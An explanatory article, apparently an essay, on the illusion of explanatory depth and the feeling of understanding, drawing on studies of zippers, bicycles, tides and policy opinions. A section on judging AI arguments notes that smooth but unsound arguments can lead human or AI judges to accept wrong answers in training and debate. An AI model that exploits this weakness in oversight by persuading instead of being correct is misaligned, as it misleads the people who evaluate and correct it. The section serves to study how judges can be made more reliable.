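# The illusion of explanatory depth and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements

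## What it is to understand, and what it is to feel that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate their ability to explain how something works. For example, a person who has used zippers since childhood may be sure they know how zippers work. If a child asks what the slider does to the teeth, the person can say that it pulls them together, but when the child asks how, the person can't explain further. The slider contains a Y-shaped channel. The two rows of teeth enter through the arms of the Y, at an angle that lets each tooth slip into a gap in the opposite row, and they leave through the stem locked together. When the slider moves back, the fork of the Y wedges the locked rows apart.

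The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people about 48 items, including the zipper, in the experiments that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts how people rated their understanding, wrote explanations and then rated themselves again. Related research examines pseudo-profound statements, which are grammatical and sound deep but have no discernible meaning, although some readers find a good deal of meaning in them. In both cases, people feel they have understood something when they haven't. This is a practical problem for anyone who must decide whether an argument is right without being able to work out the answer alone, as people and AI systems that evaluate the output of other AI systems often must.

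### An ability and a feeling

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability. People who understand something know what depends on what, and so can control, predict and explain it. For example, someone who understands a zipper can mend one. If the teeth come apart again behind the slider, they check the slider first, because a worn channel no longer lines up the two rows. They can also predict how an unfamiliar zipper will behave. Many suitcases have two sliders on one track, and they can work out from the shape of the channels that the track is open between the sliders and closes completely when they meet. Finally, they can explain the principle and answer questions about it, especially about what would have happened if something had been different.

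Each of these displays gives a rough measure of how deeply a person understands. Someone understands more if they can repair more kinds of fault, predict more precisely over a wider range of conditions, or answer more varied questions. No single display is conclusive on its own, because nobody can intervene in a past event and someone who predicts well may be unable to explain anything. Ylikoski adds that tacit skill is not enough in science, because scientists have to state the principles they rely on.

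A right answer alone is weak evidence of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable but gave a wrong explanation in words. Anyone who applied that explanation to slight variants of the problem would have got wrong answers, so a variant would have exposed the fault that the original question could not.

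Some philosophers define understanding as having an inner model of the thing. Ylikoski grants that such a model may well cause a person's ability to perform, but points out that we check the model against the performance and never the other way round. He also insists that understanding comes in degrees and concerns particular aspects of a thing. Most people who use a computer understand some of its software and nothing of its hardware, so asking what a person has understood is more useful than asking whether they have understood.

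The sense of understanding is the feeling that one understands, as distinct from understanding itself. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's image of a good explanation as a key turning in a lock, and remarks that the alchemists, whose explanations were wrong, surely felt the key turn too. Fully understanding almost anything would take more time than it is worth, so people need some signal that they know enough to act. Keil suggests, in an idea Ylikoski takes up, that the sense of understanding is this signal and prompts them to stop looking. Trout sees a danger in this, because if the feeling comes early, people stop looking early, whether or not the explanation is true.

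One of Trout's examples of feeling that one understands without understanding is the second-century astronomer Ptolemy. Ptolemy held that the earth lies at the middle of the universe and that heavy things move towards it. Once this was established, he wrote, "it is idle to seek for causes" of their motion. The flaw in his account appears when we ask what would happen if a stone were released just above the surface of the moon. On Ptolemy's view it should head for the earth, but it would fall onto the moon. Nobody in his day could test this, which helps explain why such a firm conviction could last.

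Trout uses experiments on voices to argue that people can understand something without feeling that they do. Over several days, people listened to words spoken by several talkers and believed, as they had been instructed, that they were learning the words. Later they had to pick out the words they had heard from a mixture of old and new ones, and they were faster and made fewer errors when they already knew the talker. They had learned a good deal about how each person spoke without being aware of it. Trout counts this as a form of understanding. By Ylikoski's standard it is a limited form, since the listeners could recognise voices but could not have explained what they were recognising. Ylikoski himself says only that research of this kind makes understanding without the feeling plausible.

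In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory college physics either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes in which the students worked actively. The content and handouts were identical. Students in the active classes learned more, but those in the lectures agreed more strongly that they had learned a great deal. A repeat the following semester gave the same result, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. However, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. This is perhaps because students who already hold a degree judge their own learning better, though the material was also different.

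Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the feeling of understanding. Trout would judge an explanation by its accuracy and give the feeling no weight. De Regt's reply, *Making sense of understanding* (2004), defends a pragmatic notion of understanding that bears on what we should believe. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* nevertheless places both of them among those who identify understanding by what people can do, so defining understanding as an ability does not depend on resolving their disagreement.

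### Calibration

Studies of calibration, the extent to which confidence matches accuracy, give some idea of how fallible the feeling is. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about eighty right. Trout cites a 1977 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that they were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1, which amount to 99% confidence, were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

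These were questions of fact, so the results do not by themselves show that people misjudge their grasp of explanations in the same way. Ylikoski objects that Trout draws this conclusion without citing any study of explanation, and that critics have disputed the general overconfidence effect on methodological grounds. He thinks Keil's experiments are better evidence because they test explanatory understanding directly. He is not hopeful about training the feeling of understanding to be more accurate, since research on reading has found that people do not easily learn to judge how well they have understood a text.

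A person can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, so that ability needs a separate measure. For example, if 70% of the arguments in a batch are sound, someone who rates every argument as 70% likely to be sound is perfectly calibrated.

### Scoring a judge of arguments

A judge here is a person or AI system that must decide whether an AI's answer or argument is right, often without being able to work it out alone. During training, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give more answers like the highly rated ones, so an answer that only feels right can receive the same reward as one that is right. Because there are far more answers than people could read, developers also use AI systems to grade other AI systems. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, and the hope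 is that the judge will see a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. All of these methods rely on the judge's response to an argument being some indication of whether the argument is sound, but experiments have found that convincing arguments can persuade judges to accept wrong answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study hearing and vision, separates two things that a judge's score combines. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walk on a foggy night, when you think you hear footsteps and see a faint outline. According to the theory, you merge these hints into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that someone is there, and answer "yes" if it passes a threshold called the criterion. The evidence is stronger on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

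When a judge evaluates arguments, the quantity may be little more than how convincing each argument feels. Let H be the share of sound arguments that the judge accepts and F the share of unsound ones. The function z converts a share into standard-deviation units on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. We can then describe the judge with two numbers.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

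c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′ (read "d-prime"), is discriminability, the distance between the average sound argument and the average unsound one as they strike this judge. At zero the judge cannot tell them apart. The criterion c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A judge with a c of zero leans neither way, and a negative c means a readiness to accept. (Landy measures the criterion from the average of the "nobody there" cases; subtracting half of d′ from his figure gives the c used here.)

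In an invented example, a judge reads 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments in plain wording, then another 200 of the same quality in smoother wording.

| | Plain wording | Smoother wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Unsound arguments accepted, of 100 | 40 | 57 |
| z(H) | 0.8416 | 1.2816 |
| z(F) | −0.2533 | 0.1764 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Criterion, c | −0.29 | −0.73 |
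| Accuracy | 70% | 66.5% |

Smooth wording has made the judge more willing to accept arguments, which has lowered its accuracy. Its ability to tell good arguments from bad, measured by d′, has barely changed. The judge now rejects 43 unsound arguments, down from 60, and 61% of the arguments it accepts are sound, down from 67%.

The criterion may have moved because the judge became more lenient, or because smooth wording made every argument feel more convincing while the judge's standard stayed the same. The numbers cannot distinguish these explanations, since the theory deals only in relative positions and both predict the same shares. A test that can distinguish them is to have the judge choose between two arguments, as in a debate, where there is no threshold to lower. If both sides use equally smooth wording, a formula in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and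 Todorov, 1999) implies that this judge picks the sound argument about 78% of the time, however smooth that wording is. If smoothness makes an argument feel more convincing and only the unsound side has it, the same arithmetic gives about 68%.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe real cases in which the distinction changed what people did. Instructions to juries about the meaning of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict, not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. In the 1940s, radiologists were troubled that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they used different criteria, and the remedy was to read all the images once with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

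The measures assume that the felt strength of sound arguments and that of unsound arguments each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes when the criterion changes, so the two are no longer cleanly separated. Testing these assumptions requires graded ratings from the judge, because accept-or-reject decisions cannot show whether they hold. Stanislaw and Todorov trust the equal-width assumption least. With small samples, a judge may also accept every sound argument, which makes H 100% and its z infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the number of acceptances and one to the number of arguments, for sound and unsound arguments alike.

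The best criterion depends on how common unsound arguments are and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, sound and unsound arguments are equally common. If both mistakes are also equally bad, the best c is zero, and the judge would be right about 71% of the time with either wording. By Landy's formula, a c of −0.73 would be best only if rejecting a sound argument were a little more than twice as bad as accepting an unsound one. An airport baggage screener faces a harder problem. Missing a bomb is a disaster, which calls for a low threshold for raising the alarm, but bombs are very rare, which calls for a high one. People are poor at setting their criterion in such lopsided conditions, and a judge who checks a mostly reliable AI system's work for a rare and serious error is in much the same position.

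## The illusion of explanatory depth: the experiments that found it

Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of things that take a paragraph to explain. Participants rated their understanding of how a device works lower after trying to explain it, and many were shocked at how little they knew.

### The re-rating procedure

The session begins with training because people would otherwise interpret the 1-to-7 scale differently. Participants read an explanation of how a crossbow works. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes the accompanying pictures, which illustrate how much someone at level 1, 4 or 7 could explain.

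Participants then rate "how well you feel you understand each one" of 48 items, an instruction quoted by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Critics have since argued over that wording. After rating the whole list, participants write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, giving a new rating after each one. According to Ylikoski, the new rating concerns what they knew at the start, so a lower rating corrects the first one.

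Participants next attempt a diagnostic question that they can answer only if they know the critical part of the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who repeated the procedure with some changes, asked how pulling the handle of a hand-operated air pump makes air enter the chamber. A participant might already have written that you pull the handle and the pump fills with air, without noticing that anything was missing. The answer is that pulling the handle enlarges the space inside the pump, so the pressure there drops below the pressure outside and air flows in. Participants then rate their initial understanding again.

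Finally, participants read a short expert explanation. Having seen what a good explanation contains, they rate how well they understood the device at first and how well they understand it now. Ylikoski points out that scientists have no correct expert account to check their own explanations against, and he suspects that the illusion is common in science partly for this reason.

Ratings of initial understanding dropped at each re-rating. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports a Cohen's d of 0.49, which Johnson and colleagues later calculated from the second and third of Rozenblit and Keil's twelve studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary from person to person, so the ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. If they follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining is lower than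 about 69% of the ratings before. This is a moderate effect, and the two sets of ratings overlap a good deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size between two separate groups, a study needs about 64 people in each.

### Where an explanation of a lock stops

The cylinder lock on many front doors shows how much a full explanation has to contain. The key turns a metal cylinder, called the plug, inside a fixed housing. Several narrow shafts run from the housing down into the plug. Each shaft holds a spring and, below it, two pins stacked end to end. When the lock has no key in it, the springs push the stacks down until each upper pin lies partly in the housing and partly in the plug, which stops the plug from turning.

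A key lifts the stacks of pins as it slides in, and the depth of each notch determines how far its stack rises. The right key lifts every stack until the join between its two pins is level with the edge of the plug. The upper pins are then entirely in the housing and the lower pins entirely in the plug, so the plug can turn and move the part that draws back the bolt.

Someone who opens such a lock every day might write that the notches on the key match the pins inside, and that the lock turns when they match. This is true, but the word "match" takes the place of the mechanism. The writer has not said what a pin must do to match, or that the pins come in pairs. Without that, it is hard to say why a key that lifts a stack too high fails just as surely as one that lifts it too little. (When the stack is too high, the lower pin crosses the boundary instead of the upper one.)

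Someone who has the fuller explanation, and so knows about the joins, can also work out new cases. In many buildings, a tenant's key and the caretaker's key have different notches but open the same door. A locksmith might arrange this by using a stack of three pins, which has two joins, so that each key can bring a different join level with the edge of the plug.

### Facts, film plots and procedures

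The ratings might instead have fallen because people overrate everything they know, or because any test makes them more modest. In either case, ratings should fall by a similar amount for other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil therefore asked participants to rate and then demonstrate their knowledge of the names of capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures like baking a cake.

According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives, though later experiments have complicated the result for film plots. Ylikoski adds that participants were not surprised by what they turned out to know in these areas. As an example, Shiffrin and colleagues say that people overrate their ability to explain how a toilet works more than they overrate their ability to make an international phone call.

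The comparison with procedures is especially informative because recipes and explanations of mechanisms both require several steps in the right order, and both take some effort to write down. Writing out a sequence is therefore unlikely to be what lowers the ratings. An explanation of a mechanism also has to state why each step brings about the next, whereas someone can give a complete recipe for a cake without knowing why the batter rises.

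The result for facts is compatible with the experiment on causes of death, in which people were far too sure of their answers. That experiment measured calibration, whereas Rozenblit and Keil measured whether people revised their ratings of their own knowledge. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can rate this knowledge highly, write "Sydney", and see no reason to lower the rating until someone tells them the capital is Canberra. A stable rating shows that trying to answer did not surprise the person, even if the answer was wrong.

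Rozenblit and Keil also tested natural phenomena, such as tides and rainbows, and found that people overrated their understanding of these as well. Because people don't operate tides or rainbows, the illusion cannot come only from mistaking skill in using a thing for knowledge of how it works, as people might do with a can opener or a zipper.

Tides also show how an explanation can seem complete when it is not. Many people would say that the moon's gravity pulls the sea towards it. That alone would make the water bulge only on the side facing the moon, and a coast would pass through the bulge about once a day as the earth turned. Most coasts have two high tides a day because the moon's pull weakens with distance. The moon pulls the earth as a whole more strongly than it pulls the water on the far side, so a second bulge forms there. A person may have known for years both that the moon causes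 the tides and that high tide comes twice a day, without noticing that the usual explanation accounts for only one high tide a day.

### General overconfidence and the Dunning–Kruger effect

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* distinguishes the illusion from general overconfidence by pointing to the kinds of knowledge the illusion doesn't affect. A generally overconfident person would overrate their knowledge of recipes and capitals as well as their understanding of locks. Someone can also have both, and may overrate all their knowledge a little and their understanding of mechanisms more. The name "illusion of explanatory depth" refers to this additional overrating of mechanisms.

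In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who do worst on a test tend to overestimate their performance the most. Researchers find it by comparing each person's objective score with that person's own estimate. The re-rating procedure requires no objective score or ranking of participants, because it compares people's ratings of their own understanding before and after they try to explain something.

The illusion also affects people who have studied a subject. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday topics. If the illusion were only a lack of competence, graduates should have judged their ability most accurately in the field they had studied.

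Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth contributes to the Dunning–Kruger effect. They attribute another part of that effect to regression to the mean, though researchers disagree about how large a part. The lowest scorers on a test include some people who were unlucky that day, and even if these people estimate their ability accurately, their estimates will be higher than their scores.

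### Drawing a bicycle

Rozenblit and Keil relied mainly on people's self-ratings, but in 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge directly. She chose the bicycle because it is familiar and its working parts are visible. Rozenblit and Keil had predicted that people would overrate their understanding most for mechanical objects with visible parts. Most of Lawson's non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all of these people had learned to ride, and almost half owned a bicycle.

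Participants rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7. They then drew the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame on a partial sketch of a bicycle. Next, they chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing skill could not account for all the mistakes. Finally, they rated their knowledge again.

Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair the bicycle. Some people drew a frame bar joining the front and back wheels, which would make steering impossible. Others attached the pedals to the centre of a wheel, which made the chain useless, or drew them where they could not drive the chain. People most often got the chain wrong, usually by looping it around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars.

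| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong choice | Average self-rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6, 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2, 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4, 5.6 |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% | – |

The variations rule out several other explanations for the errors. The first group might have concentrated on making a neat picture, so Lawson told the second group that their drawing ability did not matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape, and how a rider steers. These instructions did not improve the results. The second group did worse, largely because it included more women, who made more errors than men. The experts' results show that the task was not too hard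 or confusing in itself. The last group did about as well as the experts, so anyone can get the necessary information by looking at a bicycle, but many people do not remember it.

The non-experts still had a good deal of partial knowledge. Someone who guessed at all three sets of pictures would make at least one wrong choice 98% of the time, compared with 40% and 55% in the first two groups. But the non-experts were often wrong about the connection that makes the bicycle move, in which the pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the back wheel.

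In the first group, 65% of the women and 22% of the men made at least one drawing error. Age made little difference. Lawson considered whether the men had more experience, since they reported doing more repairs, but male non-experts did about as well as female experts, who cycled much more. She could not determine the cause. This is a difference in knowledge of bicycles, and people who know less do not necessarily overestimate their knowledge more.

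The experiment is weaker evidence for the illusion than its error rates suggest. The non-experts' average ratings fell by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, too little to be statistically significant. Their ratings also started near the middle of the scale, and there is no standard for how good a drawing should be to justify a 4.6. The ratings may have fallen so little because nobody told the non-experts what they had got wrong. Someone who loops the chain around both wheels still has a complete drawing, whereas someone who cannot finish a written explanation can see that it is unfinished.

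Lawson's direct test does show that people's ratings are only loosely related to what they know. People who rated their understanding of bicycles more highly made fewer errors, such as misplacing the chain, but in each of the first three groups the initial ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the number of errors.

### Children, and a second attempt

In 2004, Candice Mills and Keil tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. In one study the children judged how well they understood mechanical devices, and in another how well they knew procedures. The second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of the devices and recognised this after trying to explain them. The illusion did not occur with procedures. The difference between devices and procedures that Rozenblit and Keil had found in adults is present within the first few years of school,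 so it cannot depend on long experience of machines or on secondary-school science.

The pattern was less clear among the kindergarten children, and a rating that does not fall is hard to interpret at that age. The child may have judged correctly from the start, or may have given a poor explanation without noticing, since noticing requires some idea of what a better one would contain. Mills and Keil also had adults rate the children's explanations, to measure their quality independently of the children's own opinions.

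Adults can notice the gaps in their understanding, but noticing them once does not get rid of the illusion. Wilson had people go through the procedure twice, a week apart. Their ratings fell when they explained devices in the first session, and fell by more when they did so again in the second.

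## What a drop in self-rated understanding measures

When people rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain one, they seem to have found a gap in what they know about zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* uses the term "specificity principle" for the assumption that trying to explain a thing makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of that thing. If nothing else lowers the rating, the size of the drop is a fair measure of how much they had overrated their understanding.

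Ratings could also fall for other reasons. People often rate themselves lower the second time they are asked, even if nothing has happened in between. Some may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Others may at first take "understand" to mean knowing how to use a zipper, and only later to mean knowing how it works. And someone who fails to explain a zipper may feel less sure of their knowledge in general, including of unrelated topics such as helicopters and snow.

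These possibilities lead to different predictions. If ratings simply fall the second time people give them, they will also fall among people who explain nothing. If people reinterpret the question, wording it precisely from the start should make the fall smaller. If people lose confidence in general, they should also lower their ratings of things they never tried to explain.

### Explaining a zipper, re-rating a helicopter

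*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, by Ethan Meyers and colleagues, reports three preregistered experiments that tested these predictions. In the first, 240 online participants rated their understanding of six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each participant then explained one device and re-rated all six, whereas the usual procedure has people re-rate only what they have explained. On the 7-point scale, the average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

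According to the specificity principle, explaining a zipper gives people no reason to doubt their understanding of helicopters. It might give them some reason to doubt their understanding of sewing machines, if sewing machines seem similar to zippers. But when participants judged how similar each pair of devices was, self-rated understanding had fallen no further for devices similar to the explained one than for the rest. Participants were judging general resemblance, however, and devices that look alike can work differently.

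Everyone in that experiment explained something, so the ratings might have fallen even without an explanation. In the second experiment, with 327 people, about half copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. They had to type it because it was shown as an image. The third experiment, with 264 people, used the same design but replaced four of the devices with two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two policy questions (the effects of trade with China and of legal immigration).

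| | Before | After | Fall | Fall beyond that of the copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Second experiment: other five items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Second experiment: text copied, nothing explained | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 | – |
| Third experiment: item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Third experiment: other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
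| Third experiment: text copied, nothing explained | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 | – |

In the second experiment, people who only copied the text lowered their ratings by 0.19 points. People who explained a device lowered their ratings by 0.36 points for that device and 0.44 for the others. Subtracting 0.19 from each leaves 0.17 (47%) and 0.25 (57%), so about half of the apparent effect of explaining remains.

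The 0.17 difference is also rather uncertain. If explaining had no more effect than copying, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur 4.6% of the time. Counting differences in either direction, as researchers more often do, would double this to about 9%, above the usual cut-off of 5%. The result for the unexplained devices is much more certain.

In the third experiment, the drop in ratings for the explained item almost disappeared. People who explained speedometers or snow even raised their rating of that item while lowering their ratings of the others. Meyers and colleagues see this as evidence that participants were not just adjusting all six ratings to please the researchers, which would have moved the ratings together. Only about twenty people explained each item, so the figures for single items are imprecise. Meyers and colleagues also warn against concluding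 that people have more doubts about the items they did not explain, because the pattern differed from item to item.

More people completed the copying task than the explaining task, 172 to 156 in the second experiment and 145 to 119 in the third. Some people asked to write an explanation probably gave up, and those who stayed may have been more inclined to question themselves. The researchers reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, even though more people had dropped out. But the items had also changed, so this only partly answers the concern.

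Similar results had already appeared in an unpublished 2015 manuscript by Roeder and Nelson, which Meyers and colleagues found after finishing their own work. People who explained how a national flat tax might work then rated their understanding of merit pay for teachers lower than before. Ratings of other things could also fall after people explained how to boil an egg. This is odd if failing to explain something causes the drop, since most people can explain how to boil an egg. But Roeder and Nelson had no group that explained nothing, so some or all of the drop may have come from rating the items twice.

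Giving a second rating cannot fully explain the drop in self-rated understanding, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants also re-rated their knowledge of procedures, such as making chocolate chip cookies, and those ratings held steady.

### What people take the question to mean

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people interpret the rating question differently before and after explaining a device. Someone asked "how well do you understand an air pump?" may first think of what a pump does and how to use it. After the experimenter has asked for every step of the mechanism, they may take the same question to be about the mechanism. On this view, a person can give a lower rating the second time even though both ratings are accurate.

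One experiment with 83 students tested whether the wording of the instructions affects the drop in self-rated understanding. The researchers told some students from the start to rate how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each object. The others received the usual, vaguer instruction. The students then explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations less with the precise instruction, which left a drop for the zipper but none for the pump. This is a large effect for a small change of wording, but the experiment used only two objects and divided the students among four groups.

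Just before explaining, students in some groups listed things closely related to the object, such as buttons and Velcro for the zipper, and compared them with it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz expected the comparison to produce deeper explanations and higher ratings afterwards, but these students' ratings fell further than the other students' did. They may have seen more clearly how much a good explanation would need, or they may have found the exercise hard and rated themselves lower for that reason. Nobody graded the explanations independently, so we cannot tell whether they were better or worse.

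Meyers and colleagues worded their instructions more precisely in their second experiment, telling people to consider whether they could state "precisely how each step causes the next step". The devices and the method of recruitment stayed the same, but the average first rating was about 3.5 instead of 4.0. That difference is larger than the fall in ratings after explaining in either experiment, though some of it may be due to the experiments having different participants. The more precise wording did not eliminate the fall for the explained device, which was 0.39 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second.

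### Two effects of one explanation

If trying to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things, there may be no special illusion about mechanisms. Meyers and colleagues consider two possibilities. People may hold a separate illusion about each device or phenomenon, and failing to explain one may make them doubt the rest. Or they may be overconfident in general, and any failure could lower their confidence in everything. Experiments with devices and weather can't distinguish these possibilities, because all the ratings should fall in either case. Procedures are a better test because general overconfidence should extend to them too.

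*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, where Meyers and colleagues also worked, includes this test among six preregistered experiments. People did not show the illusion for common procedures, which counts against general overconfidence. Contrary to earlier research, they did show it for the plots of familiar films, so the illusion may extend beyond devices and natural phenomena. In a plot, as in a mechanism, each event has to bring about the next, and people may remember a film's scenes without remembering what connects them.

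Another of the experiments is harder to interpret. It used a design that had previously produced the illusion but added procedures to the list of items participants rated, and this time they showed no illusion. Perhaps rating the procedures reminded people what it is like to know every step of something, so they rated the other items more modestly from the start. Whatever the reason, the size of the drop in ratings seems to depend partly on which other items are on the list.

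The thesis also used ChatGPT to grade how well people had explained each item. For the items they explained, people lowered their ratings more when their first rating was further above the quality of their explanation. There was no such relationship for the items they had not explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain something makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things.

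Part of that relationship may be arithmetic, because the drop and the amount of overrating are both calculated by subtracting from the first rating. Someone who happened to give too high a number at first would score high on both, even without noticing any gap in their understanding. A measure of quality that does not involve the first rating would provide better evidence.

In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, Wilson and Marsh (2024) had 69 students rate their understanding of 12 household devices, explain six of them, re-rating each immediately afterward, and then re-rate the other six. Research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the places where one part acts on another. Students who gave fewer links lowered their ratings of the explained devices more, but the number of links did not predict how far their ratings of the unexplained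 devices fell. This fits the two-effects model, though 69 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship between the number of links and the drop for unexplained devices.

However, in a larger experiment by Wilson, the number of links in an explanation no longer reliably predicted the drop in self-rated understanding in the final analysis. People's sense of how complete their own explanation was did predict the drop in both experiments. The second rating may therefore depend more on how the explanation felt to its writer than on what it contained.

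Wilson and Marsh also found that ratings fell further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. The averages they report imply falls of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 points respectively. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people overgeneralise from their failures, but the order of the tasks could also explain the difference. People re-rated the unexplained devices only after all six explanations, when they had had the most opportunity to become discouraged, whereas they re-rated most of the explained devices earlier. Because every group gave explanations, we also cannot subtract the effect of rating things twice.

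### A week later

Wilson's two-session experiment shows that some of the loss of confidence can last at least a week, though Meyers and colleagues expected it to be short-lived. When 133 students returned after seven to ten days, they rated their understanding of the devices they had explained slightly higher than at the end of the first session, but well below their original ratings. Wilson excluded ratings of any device a student had looked up in the meantime. Explaining the same devices again lowered the average rating only a little further, from 3.13 to 2.93.

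The second session also included new devices, such as a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner. The students rated their understanding of the new devices they were about to explain at 2.91 on average, about as low as for the devices from the first session, and did not lower these ratings significantly after explaining them. Wilson takes this as a sign that the correction lasted and extended to household devices in general. It could also mean that the students had learned what the experimenter counted as understanding and now applied a stricter standard. Or the new devices may have been harder. All the students had been through the first session, so there were no ratings of the new devices from people who had not.

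Wilson argues that the lasting fall rules out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second measurement. A simpler reason to doubt that explanation is that regression pulls low ratings up as well as high ratings down, so it should not lower a whole group's average unless the researchers picked items with high ratings. Here they chose which devices each person would explain without regard to the ratings.

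### Political opinions after a failed explanation

If people really discover how little they understand, they might change what they think or do. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, looked for such a change in politics. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After people explained how two policies worked, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

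Participants' opinions became more moderate too. Fernbach and colleagues scored extremity from 0 to 3, as the distance from the middle of a 7-point scale running from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Among those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People might have felt obliged to soften an opinion they had just explained badly, so another group gave their opinions only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19.

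A second experiment compared explaining how a policy would work with listing reasons for one's position on it. Someone might support cap and trade because polluters ought to pay, but that reason does not explain how trading permits would reduce emissions. People who listed reasons lowered their ratings of understanding only slightly and did not change their opinions. Those who explained how the policy would work lowered their ratings more and became more moderate. The comparison included only 112 people, 47 of whom gave explanations.

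In the last experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down, or give to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the comparison of explanations and reasons twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the donation experiment once, with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions became no more moderate, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. They also checked whether the new effects were so small that the original experiments could hardly have detected them, and only one effect passed this check.

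Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and even found more extreme positions among those who had set out their understanding of a policy. They used more controversial issues than Fernbach and colleagues, in the aftermath of serious political conflict, so this reversal may not occur elsewhere. But together with the American replications, the study leaves little reason to expect that explaining a policy will moderate people's views of it.

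Only the fall in self-rated understanding held up. The distinction between mechanisms and reasons may explain why opinions did not change with it. A person who believes that polluters ought to pay can discover that they don't know how emissions trading works and keep that belief. Attempts to reduce prejudice in the same way have also had difficulty. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo tested whether lowering people's confidence in their understanding of policies would weaken the link between seeing a group's views as different and being prejudiced against it. Their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

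Failing to explain something may also make people more willing to listen to experts. In an earlier study that Meyers and colleagues describe, people gave their opinions on economic issues and then learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought. Those who had first tried to explain something moved further towards the economists than towards the public. This held whether they had tried to explain the issue itself or how a helicopter takes off, so here too the loss of confidence seems to have been general.

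### How far people overrate themselves

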